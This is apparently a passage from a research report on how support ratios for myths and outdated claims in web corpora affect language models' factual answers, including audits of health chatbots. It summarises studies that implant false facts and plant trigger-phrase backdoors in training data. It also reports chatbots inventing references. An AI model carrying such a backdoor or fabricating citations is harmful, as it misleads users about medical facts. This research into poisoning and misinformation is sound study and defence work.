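Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When four sizes of GPT-3 were asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

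Small models did better partly because their answers contained little information. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow vague replies. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

These results have a rival explanation. Because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, they might have collected questions with confusing wording instead of questions about popular errors. They checked this in three ways:

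- GPT-Neo/J showed a similar decline with size, although nobody had used it to select the questions.
- The researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. On these versions, larger models did better.
- Paraphrasing the questions left the scores much the same.

Given these checks, odd wording probably didn't cause most of the errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out subtler weaknesses to do with meaning. They also inferred that the false answers were common in the training text without counting them.

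*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classes the TruthfulQA result as "unwanted imitation". However, performance on such tasks does not always keep falling as models grow. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested models of up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on eleven tasks, not including TruthfulQA, where performance had fallen with size. On six of them, performance fell at first and then recovered in the largest models. Wei and colleagues suggest that only a sufficiently large model can avoid a tempting but mistaken reading of the task.

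*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Google's PaLM 2 models judged claims taken from fact-checking articles. The smaller models did little better than chance, while larger ones reached up to 80% accuracy. The decline that Lin and colleagues found therefore describes models of around 2021 and can't be used to predict how a much larger model will answer.

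### Errors that agree

A popular error is hard for a model to avoid partly because everyone who makes it gives the same wrong answer. Suppose 100 documents answer a question, 40 of them correctly. The table shows which answer a model would rank first if its probabilities exactly matched each answer's share of the documents.

| How the 60 wrong documents divide | Documents giving the right answer | Documents giving the most common wrong answer | Top-ranked answer |
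|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers, 6 documents each | 40 | 6 | Right |
| Two answers, 30 documents each | 40 | 30 | Right |
| 45 documents agree, 15 are scattered | 40 | 45 | Wrong |
| All 60 agree | 40 | 60 | Wrong |

The right answer ranks first unless a single wrong answer appears in more documents. Here, more than two-thirds of the mistaken documents would have to give the same wrong answer. With greedy decoding, the model would therefore answer correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the last two, whereas with random sampling it would be wrong 60% of the time in all four.

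A misconception is more likely to become a model's top answer than the same number of unrelated slips, because people who share a misconception, such as that red enrages bulls, all write the same thing. People who misremember the height of a mountain write many different figures, so no single wrong figure is repeated as often.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) supports the assumption that relative frequency affects which answer a model favours. The experiment continued the training of existing models on short biographies of pairs of people. It varied how much more often a cue, such as an institution, appeared with one person than with the other, and restarted from the same saved model each time. In all nine runs, a more uneven split shifted the model further towards the person who had appeared more often with the cue. The effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama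 model, so the same imbalance in a corpus may produce quite different answers from different models.

### Contradictory mathematics

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics to test whether training favours the right answer when a corpus gives right and wrong answers equally often. Each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the corpus the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

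The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. This exaggerates a model's accuracy when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten errors. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any one error, although the model has only copied the proportions in its training text.

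Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the errors that the program writing the problems could have produced:

correct share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that only copies the proportions scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so training favoured the correct solutions only modestly. On the usual comparison, the same model scored 87.4%.

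Smaller models scored below 50% on this corpus (18.6% to 44.1%), partly because they gave probability to answers that never appeared in training. On a related corpus with no false rule, the smallest model still put about a third of its probability on wrong answers.

When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size scored at or slightly below 50%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the correct and false solutions were the same length. Krestnikov found the same contrast in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, which scored between 54% and 57% with random errors and about 50% with a consistent rule.

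The main experiments gave no evidence that models can filter out a consistent falsehood. In one exception, the 86-million-parameter model scored 55.6% when a different false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

Krestnikov also had the models solve problems by greedy decoding. The 86-million-parameter model trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for the one whose training errors followed a consistent rule. Scattered errors can produce such a gap without any extra preference for the truth, as in the table above.

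Frequency mattered a great deal when the errors followed the same false rule. When 40% of the training solutions were correct and 60% followed the false rule, models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 20% were correct, they did so in 90% of pairs.

### The explanations Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper explained these results by compression. A model can store one false rule compactly, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. By this explanation, training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress, which is usually the true set because truth is more orderly than error. Two experiments seemed to support this, but neither result held under the stricter measure.

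In the first experiment, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with several and assigned one at random to each problem. With two rules instead of one, the correct solution's success in the usual comparison rose from 47% to 79%. But its share against all possible errors stayed at 48%, because the models had only divided the probability of an error between two wrong answers.

The second experiment kept a single false rule but made it longer, so that a model had to store more numbers to apply it. The correct share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the false answer in the corpus, but fell to 51.3% when measured against every answer the rule could have produced.

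Krestnikov withdrew two further claims. One was that models favour false solutions when errors are consistent, but this apparent preference turned out to arise because the false solutions were shorter. The other was that models of every size favour the truth over random errors.

The score was lower when a model could predict which error would appear. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, a model of 474 million parameters scored 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the error was random. Even so, the correct solution remained more likely than the false one the rule selected. The lower score may reflect only the model's lower confidence in the correct solution.

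These figures can't be applied directly to claims about medicine or law, because nobody can list every false sentence about arthritis the way a program can list every error it might make in an arithmetic problem. Krestnikov tried a simpler test on Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo" and so on. Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they didn't filter out this consistent falsehood either. Random replacements allowed too many possible versions for the comparison to mean much.

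The mathematics corpora also lack features that might help a model trained on web text tell true claims from false ones. Their correct and false solutions share a style and have no named source. On the web, a page that promotes magnets for arthritis may look quite different from a medical review, and its claims may conflict with much else in the corpus.

### Clues to a document's reliability

A model can lower its penalty by inferring what kind of document it is processing. For example, a model that has learned how medical reviews are written and what they usually conclude can better predict the next sentence of one. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that models learn to separate true statements from false ones in this way. In this account, reliable writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts.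 A model groups these writers into a truthful "persona" and can then continue a text as such a writer would.

If this is right, a model's answer depends on what kind of writing the question resembles, as well as on how many documents support each answer. A model might learn both the popular account of bulls and the correct one, then give the popular one after a casual question and the correct one after a passage from a zoology textbook.

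Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of this in Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it processed TruthfulQA questions, before it generated any answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy. Always guessing "untruthful" would have been right roughly 60% of the time, since that share of Alpaca's answers was untruthful.

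After further training on truthful answers to 80% of the questions, Alpaca answered 58% of the remaining questions truthfully, up from 32%, as judged by humans. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no such gain. The test questions concerned different facts from the training questions, so Alpaca had probably already learned many of the correct answers but had been giving the popular ones instead.

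The model may also have learned a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model can raise its score just by answering "no" more often. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

Researchers have since tried to remove such shortcuts from the tests. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) includes instructions for writing false answers that contain negations and a hedge but still assert the myth, so a model can't identify the true answer by looking for negations.

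To test the role of the training text, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on invented arithmetic. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning, and each equation was labeled with the "agent" that produced it. In one corpus, each agent was either reliable about every symbol or unreliable about every symbol. A model trained on this corpus could predict how an agent would use a symbol that the agent had never used in training. In a second corpus, each agent was right about a different set of symbols, and the predictions of a model trained on it followed no clear pattern.

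*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with larger models and written descriptions. The researchers trained the models on two news outlets' conflicting accounts of chatbots, along with examples that matched one outlet more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer.

In both experiments, each statement has a named source, whereas a model trained on web text usually has to infer reliability from style and content. Those clues could help it discount a crude advertisement, but they would help little with an outdated hospital leaflet or an error that otherwise careful writers repeat.

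### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that a model could learn to distinguish true statements from false ones even when they don't differ in style. If false statements tend to occur in the same documents, a model that detects one can adjust its predictions for the next.

They worked out the benefit for artificial texts containing two facts each. In a proportion ρ of the texts, both facts are correct, and in the rest, both are random. When there are very many possible answers, a model that can tell which kind of text it has reduces its average penalty on the second fact by:

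−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is greatest, at one bit, when half the texts are correct, and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are correct. Even when the saving was that small, the trained models learned to distinguish true texts from false ones. They memorised the individual facts within about 1,000 batches of training text but needed about 7,500 to learn the distinction.

Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of articles with labelled events as evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certain-false". If these were scattered independently, two events from the same article would both have that label about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that.

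The label "certain-false" marks an event that the text says did not happen, not a false claim. Annotators for *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had instructions to judge each event from the text alone. In the sentence "The fleet never reached the harbour", the arrival is certain-false, even though the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that mentions of things that did not happen cluster in the same articles. False claims plausibly cluster as well, since a shop that sells magnets for arthritis may sell other doubtful remedies, but this collection can't confirm it.

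Ravfogel and colleagues have better evidence that earlier statements affect a model's answers. They had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks, after either true or false sentences of the same kind. The correct language was about four and a half times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. A user who includes several false statements in a question may therefore be less likely to get a correct answer.

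Their theory also treats the most frequent answer for each subject as the true one. It can explain how a model recognises an unusual falsehood, but not how the model could reject a myth that is more common in the corpus than the correct account. The model would need some other clue to do that, such as how accurate the source is on other subjects.

### True, or only plausible?

A model can also score well on ordinary true-or-false questions by judging how plausible a statement sounds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates truth from plausibility. The prompt begins with easy examples, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The test statements are either surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year", or common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". A model that judges by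 plausibility will get both kinds wrong.

Wen and colleagues ran this test on versions of Olmo 3 saved at intervals during pretraining. The model moved back and forth between answers that matched the truth and answers that matched what seemed plausible, sometimes switching suddenly from one saved version to the next.

The most striking results come from a different test, in which the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model with 32 billion parameters could either solve the next sum or continue the sequence. It solved 81% of the sums after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

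All the saved versions were trained on the same randomly shuffled mix, so the overall balance of true and false text can't have changed much between neighbouring versions. A model can therefore give the popular answer at one point in training and the correct answer soon afterwards, even though the corpus's support ratio is fixed. This may be one reason Jia and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the ratios and models' answers.

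Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and simple shortcuts compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training helps determine which prevails. In a small trial, they chose training text that had earlier favoured one or the other, and the model's behaviour settled in the intended direction. The trial used only the number-sequence test, so it doesn't show that the same selection would work for misconceptions.

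These were also base models that labeled statements after seeing a list of examples. Post-training may reduce the swings for an assistant that answers ordinary questions. Larger models followed the shortcuts less often but still did so on harder tasks.

### How much false text is enough?

To measure how much false text it takes to change an answer, researchers usually train an existing model further instead of pretraining a new one for each amount of false text. Further training can require more false text than pretraining because the model has usually learned the correct answer already. But it can also require less, because the false text is highly concentrated and comes last, with no later training on ordinary web pages to weaken its effect.

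*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. For each simple question, such as which animal runs fastest, the researchers paired the correct answer (the cheetah) with a plausible wrong one (the tiger). They then wrote versions of both in the style of news, forums, encyclopaedias and other sources, and varied the share that was false.

| False share of the further training text | Answers that repeated the false claim |
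|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, and up to about 64% |

The share of false text had a large effect, but even entirely false text didn't change every answer. According to the study's abstract, text that was 50% to 100% false changed more than 55% of answers, which doesn't match the detailed result for 50%. An earlier abstract of *Layer of Truth* calls the necessary exposure "minimal". The closest support in the full results is a visible shift after about 100,000 tokens of entirely false text.

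The further training text contained only these questions and answers, so a 10% false share means that a tenth of all the text in that training was false, and on only 52 subjects. On the web, a claim may have a support ratio of 10% and still occupy less than a millionth of the corpus. The percentages in the table therefore don't show the effect of a support ratio in Dolma.

How much false text it takes for a model to learn a false claim also depends on how believable the claim is. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that Llama wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

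After training on documents that put the usual temperature for baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used the wrong figure in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Implanted claims that weren't obviously absurd generally persisted even when the researchers told the model to question what it had learned or had another model argue against them.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of the true inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the mistakes in a text about that law, the model could identify it as false.

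A false fact also carried over to related questions better when the model was trained on many kinds of document than when it was trained on paraphrases of a single description. This suggests that a hundred different articles asserting a myth may affect a model's answers more than a hundred copies of one article, although the experiment didn't test exact copies.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained single-fact models for comparison on 10,000 documents per fact. Neither that figure nor the 40,000 is a minimum, because the researchers chose amounts they expected to work. Dolma has more documents than either figure supporting a link between vaccines and autism, an estimated 46,000, but they are scattered among billions of others and outnumbered by rebuttals.

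A much smaller number, 250 documents, often comes up in discussions of how easily false text can corrupt a model. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish. The finished models wrote normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, then produced gibberish. The experiment did not test whether false text changes a model's factual beliefs.

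The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The models needed about the same number whether they had trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion, so additional clean text didn't dilute the effect.

However, that clean text didn't contradict the trigger, because it contained no examples of the phrase followed by normal writing, whereas a corpus that contains a medical myth usually also contains rebuttals. Souly and colleagues didn't ask the models any factual questions, so their result can't show that 250 web pages would make a model accept that vaccines cause autism.

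It does show that a model can learn from a few hundred documents in a very large corpus. The 330 documents in Dolma that support magnets for arthritis may therefore be enough to matter, especially as they outnumber the documents against. The closest parallel would be a claim that no one has rebutted, like the invented moss tea for migraine. To find out how many pages a model needs to learn such a claim, researchers would have to pretrain models from scratch with different numbers of pages about the tea and then ask each model about it.

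## How far does web text on health depart from medical consensus?

Researchers have been checking the accuracy of online health information since the 1990s, usually by collecting pages or posts on one subject and comparing them with medical guidelines. Together, their studies cover far more subjects than the twelve claims that Jia and colleagues counted. But these studies sample what people find through search engines or on social media, and a crawler gathering training text may collect a different mix.

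### Misinformation on social media, by topic

*Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* (Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, 2021) reviewed 69 studies from before March 2019. Of these, 53 reported the share of posts that contained misinformation, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. The table groups those results by topic.

| Topic | Studies with a figure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
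| Drugs and smoking | 13 | 0% | 59% | 98% |
| Long-term diseases, such as cancer and diabetes | 10 | 22% | 40.5% | 77% |
| Vaccines | 18 | 1% | 30% | 74% |
| Eating disorders | 5 | 22% | 29% | 36% |
| Epidemics | 4 | 0% | 13.5% | 60% |
| Medical treatments | 3 | 0% | 2% | 30% |

Estimates often vary more between studies of the same topic than between topics, partly because researchers count different things. Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez count claims based on anecdote as well as false and misleading ones. Several of the drug studies looked for posts that promote or normalise smoking a water pipe or using cannabis. A post can make smoking look glamorous without stating anything false, so the high figures for drugs don't mean that most posts contradict medical consensus.

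The review's abstract gives a single figure for some topics, such as 30% for treatments and 36% for diets and eating disorders. Each of these matches the highest result in its group. The abstract's 32% for vaccines is the share of the 69 studies that dealt with vaccines, but a later review of reviews, *Infodemics and health misinformation* (2022), lists it among estimates of how much misinformation there is.

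*Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains* (Çeleğen and Sarıöz, 2026) pooled surveys that asked people about the misinformation they had come across. Such surveys depend on what people notice and remember, so they can't measure the share of posts that are false.

### Why suspicious posts can't give a prevalence

Much of the variation comes from how researchers choose the posts they read. Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, studied 24 Reddit communities that discuss breast, lung, colon or prostate cancer. They expected misinformation to be too rare for a random sample to be a good use of their specialists' time, so they had language models sort the posts first. Two cancer specialists then reviewed 200 posts that the models agreed were misinformation and 200 that the models agreed were not. After a third specialist settled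 the disagreements, 161 of the 400 posts (40%) counted as misinformation.

The 40% figure depends on the choice to fill half the sample with suspicious posts. If all 161 posts came from that half, a sample of 100 suspicious posts and 300 others would have given about 20%, even with the same communities and specialists.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues then used GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash to label the other 133,813 posts. GPT-4o labelled 2.19% as misinformation and Gemini 2.75%. Both models flagged 1.29% of the posts, and at least one flagged 3.65%. The researchers warn that neither the 40% nor the 1.29% is an estimate of how common cancer misinformation is.

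A single model's estimate is no more reliable, because classification errors matter most when what is being counted is rare. If 1% of posts contain misinformation and a model correctly classifies 98% of posts of either kind, it will flag almost 3% of posts, and two-thirds of those will contain no misinformation.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the prevalence of misinformation from a sample like this by weighting each group by its share of the whole collection. Suppose that models flag 2% of all posts and specialists agree with 80% of those flags. The flagged posts then contribute 1.6 percentage points to the total. If the specialists also read 200 unflagged posts and find no misinformation, the true rate among unflagged posts could still be as high as 1.5%. Because those posts make up 98% of the collection, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 3.1%. The Reddit sample has a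 further gap because it leaves out posts that the sorting models classified differently.

Among the posts that both models flagged, about 29% accepted the false claim, 32% asked about it and 20% did both. Some flagged posts therefore don't assert misinformation, for example when a patient only asks whether a herbal remedy can replace chemotherapy.

Other cancer studies sample popular content. *Assessing the role of conspiracy beliefs in oncological treatment decisions* cites a study that found misinformation in 32.5% of the 200 most popular social media articles on four common cancers. It also cites a review in which the figure for top cancer content ranged from 11% to 100%. Popular articles suit studies of what readers see, but a corpus may include an article with a million readers only once, alongside thousands of posts that hardly anyone read.

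### Web pages about vaccines and diet

Studies of websites cover text closer to what most pretraining corpora contain. *Fake News or Weak Science?* (2018) examined the results of Google searches for "autism vaccine" in six languages, with 200 websites per search. Depending on the search, 12% to 24% of the sites took a negative stance on vaccines and 43% to 70% took a positive one. Among the sites that took a side, the negative share was therefore somewhere between 15% and 36%.

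Jia and colleagues report a support ratio of 31% for vaccines and autism in Dolma, which falls within that range. The figures are only roughly comparable, because a site can oppose vaccines for reasons unrelated to autism.

On Google.com, the first negative site came 43rd in the results, so few people would have scrolled down to it. The Italian, Portuguese and Mandarin searches each had two negative sites in the top ten. A low ranking doesn't protect a language model the way it protects readers, because a crawler can collect the 43rd site as well as the first, and the corpus doesn't record where Google ranked them.

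Results from other searches vary widely. *Parental Online Information Access and Childhood Vaccination Decisions in North America* describes an American study in which 41% of the first 100 Google results opposed vaccination. In another study, 24% of the first ten results opposed it on the American version of Google, compared with 13% on the Canadian version. *An audit of the quality of online immunisation information* (2017) found that 10 of 75 sites (13%) available to Australian parents did not support immunisation.

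*Comparing the quality of pro- and anti-vaccination online information* covers 1,093 web pages, 43% of which opposed vaccination. The researchers designed the sample to include similar numbers of pages on each side, and they warn against using the split to estimate how common each view is on the web.

Reviews of diet pages report more errors. *Content accuracy and readability of dietary advice available on webpages* (Fappa and Micheli, 2024) reviewed 29 studies, most of which compared pages with official guidelines. The studies found inconsistent information on 16% to 49.6% of sites, and on 54% to 94% of sites about weight loss. *Quality and accuracy of online nutrition-related information* (Denniss, Lindberg and McNaughton, 2023) reviewed 64 studies, 47 of which assessed accuracy. It classed the information's accuracy as poor in 23 of those 47, including all four on weight loss, all three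 on supplements and the only one on sports nutrition.

The vaccine and diet studies measure different things, so these figures don't show that diet pages are several times worse than vaccine pages. The vaccine studies count pages that oppose vaccination, whereas a diet page may fail because a single recommendation departs from a guideline, which may have been issued after the page was published. Denniss and colleagues also based their ratings on how favourably each study's researchers wrote about the information, and they judged only 13 of the 64 studies to have a low risk of bias.

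The diet studies may miss some of the worst pages too. Eight of the 29 studies in Fappa and Micheli's review excluded sites that aimed to sell a specific product, but a web crawl would still include those sites.

Denniss and colleagues distinguish accuracy from quality, which in these studies means features such as references, balance and disclosure of who paid for the page. Two studies found weak correlations between quality and accuracy, of 0.25 and 0.18. In a third, almost half of the low-quality sites contained accurate information. Filtering a corpus by these features would therefore be a poor way to remove inaccurate dietary advice.

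### Medical text that nobody checks

Alber and colleagues examined training data instead of search results. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset they examined came from unmoderated web sources.

That percentage shows that a large part of a model's medical vocabulary can come from sources that no editor checks, though it doesn't measure how often the text is wrong.

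Alber and colleagues inserted medical misinformation into a training dataset so that it made up 0.001% of the data. According to Artsi and colleagues, harmful completions then rose by 4.8% in response to prompts designed to provoke them. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

Such tests probably failed to detect the damage for two reasons. A benchmark averages over many questions, so new errors on a few subjects hardly affect the score. Many benchmarks also supply a list of possible answers, and a model may pick the right one but still write something false when it has to answer in its own words.

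The experiment involved deliberate tampering, but ordinary web text can contain false claims in similar proportions. If an average page is 1,000 tokens long, the estimated 46,000 documents in Dolma that support a link between vaccines and autism contain 46 million tokens, or 0.002% of the corpus. This is twice the share in the experiment. Dolma contains more documents that rebut the link than support it, which may limit the effect of the false claims.

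Alber and colleagues also screened answers for harm by checking them against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

### Half of 250 answers

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) describes an audit of chatbots published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, researchers gave each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) ten prompts on each of five topics, for 250 answers in total. Specialists called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a member of the public towards ineffective treatment, or cause harm if followed without professional advice. They also looked for false balance, in which an answer gives scientific and unscientific claims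 equal standing.

They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. Prompts with a fixed set of possible answers got much better responses.

*AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives each topic a score. Higher scores mean worse answers.

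| Topic | Mean z-score |
|---|---|
| Vaccines | −2.57 |
| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | +4.35 |

The scores rank the topics but don't give the percentage of bad answers in each. The ranking is also based on only ten prompts per topic, so one unusually difficult nutrition prompt could have added five bad answers, one from each chatbot.

The researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or inadvisable treatment, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The 50% figure is therefore not a reliable guide to how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer. Wording also had a large effect in Jia and colleagues' test.

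Companies have since replaced the versions in the audit, and some newer models have done better on other medical questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) evaluated four chatbots' answers about a type of wrist injury, 11 from each. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers that contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The researchers judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful.

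Chatbots are still weak at providing references. In the BMJ Open audit, none produced a fully accurate reference list. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) reports that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

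Few people sell miracle cures for wrist injuries or campaign against their treatment, so these newer results can't show whether the gap between vaccines and nutrition has closed.

### Does rebuttal explain the ranking?

Health agencies, charities and fact-checkers regularly publish corrections to myths about vaccines and cancer, and a model trained on the web learns from the corrections as well as the myths. Companies that sell diets, sports supplements and stem-cell treatments may face much less opposition. This difference could explain why the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer.

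There is good evidence that institutions supply much of the text in favour of vaccines. In *Comparing the quality of pro- and anti-vaccination online information*, governmental, public and international bodies owned 54% of the pages supporting vaccination, while almost half of the opposing pages had .com addresses. Jia and colleagues' counts also fit the explanation, since the widely ridiculed claim about microchips in vaccines had a far lower support ratio than the claim about magnets and arthritis.

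The evidence on whether selling makes text less accurate is mixed. Fappa and Micheli found that commercial diet sites were worse than others. Denniss and colleagues found four studies in which commercial publishers were less accurate, but one in which commercial health channels were the most accurate. Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez report that private companies posted most of the YouTube material about medical treatments to promote their products, and that this material was generally accurate. A company that sells surgical equipment to hospitals has less reason to contradict doctors than one that sells weight-loss pills to the public.

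Cancer is the most useful case because it attracts both rebuttals and people selling cures. Of the Reddit posts that both models flagged, 45% were about unproven or alternative treatments. In Dolma, documents that support Gerson therapy for cancer slightly outnumber those that reject it. Yet the chatbots did almost as well on cancer as on vaccines. If web text explains this, rebuttals seem to matter more than the amount of selling.

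But the ranking may have little to do with web text. Vaccine questions often have a firm answer. The evidence on diet is weaker, and an open-ended question about the best diet tends to produce a list of doubtful suggestions. Developers may also have taken extra care with vaccines and cancer in post-training, because a bad answer on either could kill someone. The audit tested finished assistants, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

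The audit's researchers suggest that chatbots give worse answers because they are trained on forums and social media and have access to only the 30% to 50% of published studies that are free to read. The researchers did not examine any training data. Paywalls also affect research on vaccines and cancer, so they can't by themselves explain why nutrition came last.

A better test would compare claims within a single topic, such as nutrition, using base models as well as assistants. Specialists have often rebutted the claim that juice diets remove toxins from the body, but they have written much less about many supplements. If models were more accurate about juice diets than about equally baseless supplement claims, differences between fields of medicine could not explain the gap.

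## How long do abandoned claims stay in the corpus?

Unlike a myth, an outdated claim agreed with the best evidence when it was written. Many such claims came from specialists with nothing to sell, such as the paediatricians who once advised withholding peanuts, so a filter that checks the source would keep their pages.

Quality filters do little to favour newer text either. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares text from different years in three filtered web corpora, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. The content changed considerably over the years, but the quality scores stayed relatively stable. *CORTEX* classifies about half of a web corpus as time-invariant, meaning that it doesn't matter when someone reads it. The share rises to 64% in the high-quality part, so more than a third of that part could still go out of date.

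### How old text accumulates

Suppose 1,000 new pages a year support a claim for 15 years, and specialists then reverse their view. After that, nobody repeats the old claim, and 1,500 new pages a year state the new one.

| Years after the reversal | Pages with the old claim | Pages with the new claim | Support ratio of the old claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 15,000 | 7,500 | 67% |
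| 10 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 50% |
| 20 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 33% |

The new view needs ten years to draw level, even though it gathers pages faster than the old one ever did. In practice some writers go on repeating the old claim, which lengthens the wait:

years to parity = old pages at the reversal ÷ (new-view pages a year − pages a year that still repeat the old claim)

If 500 pages a year still repeat the old claim, parity takes 15,000 ÷ (1,500 − 500) = 15 years.

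After a site owner, such as a hospital, deletes or corrects a page, the old version can still enter a new corpus through an old crawl, because developers combine crawls from many years (Olmo 3 drew on 104 crawls). *Dated Data* (2024) documents this effect for Wikipedia. A Common Crawl archive from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. RedPajama includes a direct copy of Wikipedia, yet more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents are versions from before 2023. A model trained on RedPajama was best at predicting versions from around mid-2019.

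The most direct estimate of the age of web text comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), which looked up when the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, first recorded each of a million page addresses from the C4 corpus. The paper estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail written 10 to 20 years before the crawl. The archive held only about 65% of the addresses in C4. It also sometimes recorded a page months after the page was created, so the true ages are somewhat greater.

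The evidence for a recent crawl is only indirect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl, excluding those with very little text, contain text that AI wrote or edited. Such text was rare before 2022, so people must have published or revised roughly a quarter of the pages since then. That is a minimum, because the estimate doesn't show how old the other pages are. A recent page can also repeat an old claim, especially if the model that wrote it learned from older pages.

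### Medical questions whose answers changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tests whether language models give old medical conclusions from memory. Its questions come from the systematic reviews of Cochrane, an international organisation that updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions.

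Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and for 512 of them the verdict had changed. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little. Those 512 questions form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, and two annotators checked every verdict in it by hand.

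Vladika and colleagues asked eight models these questions without giving them any documents, then scored the answers against both the old verdicts and the new ones. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100.

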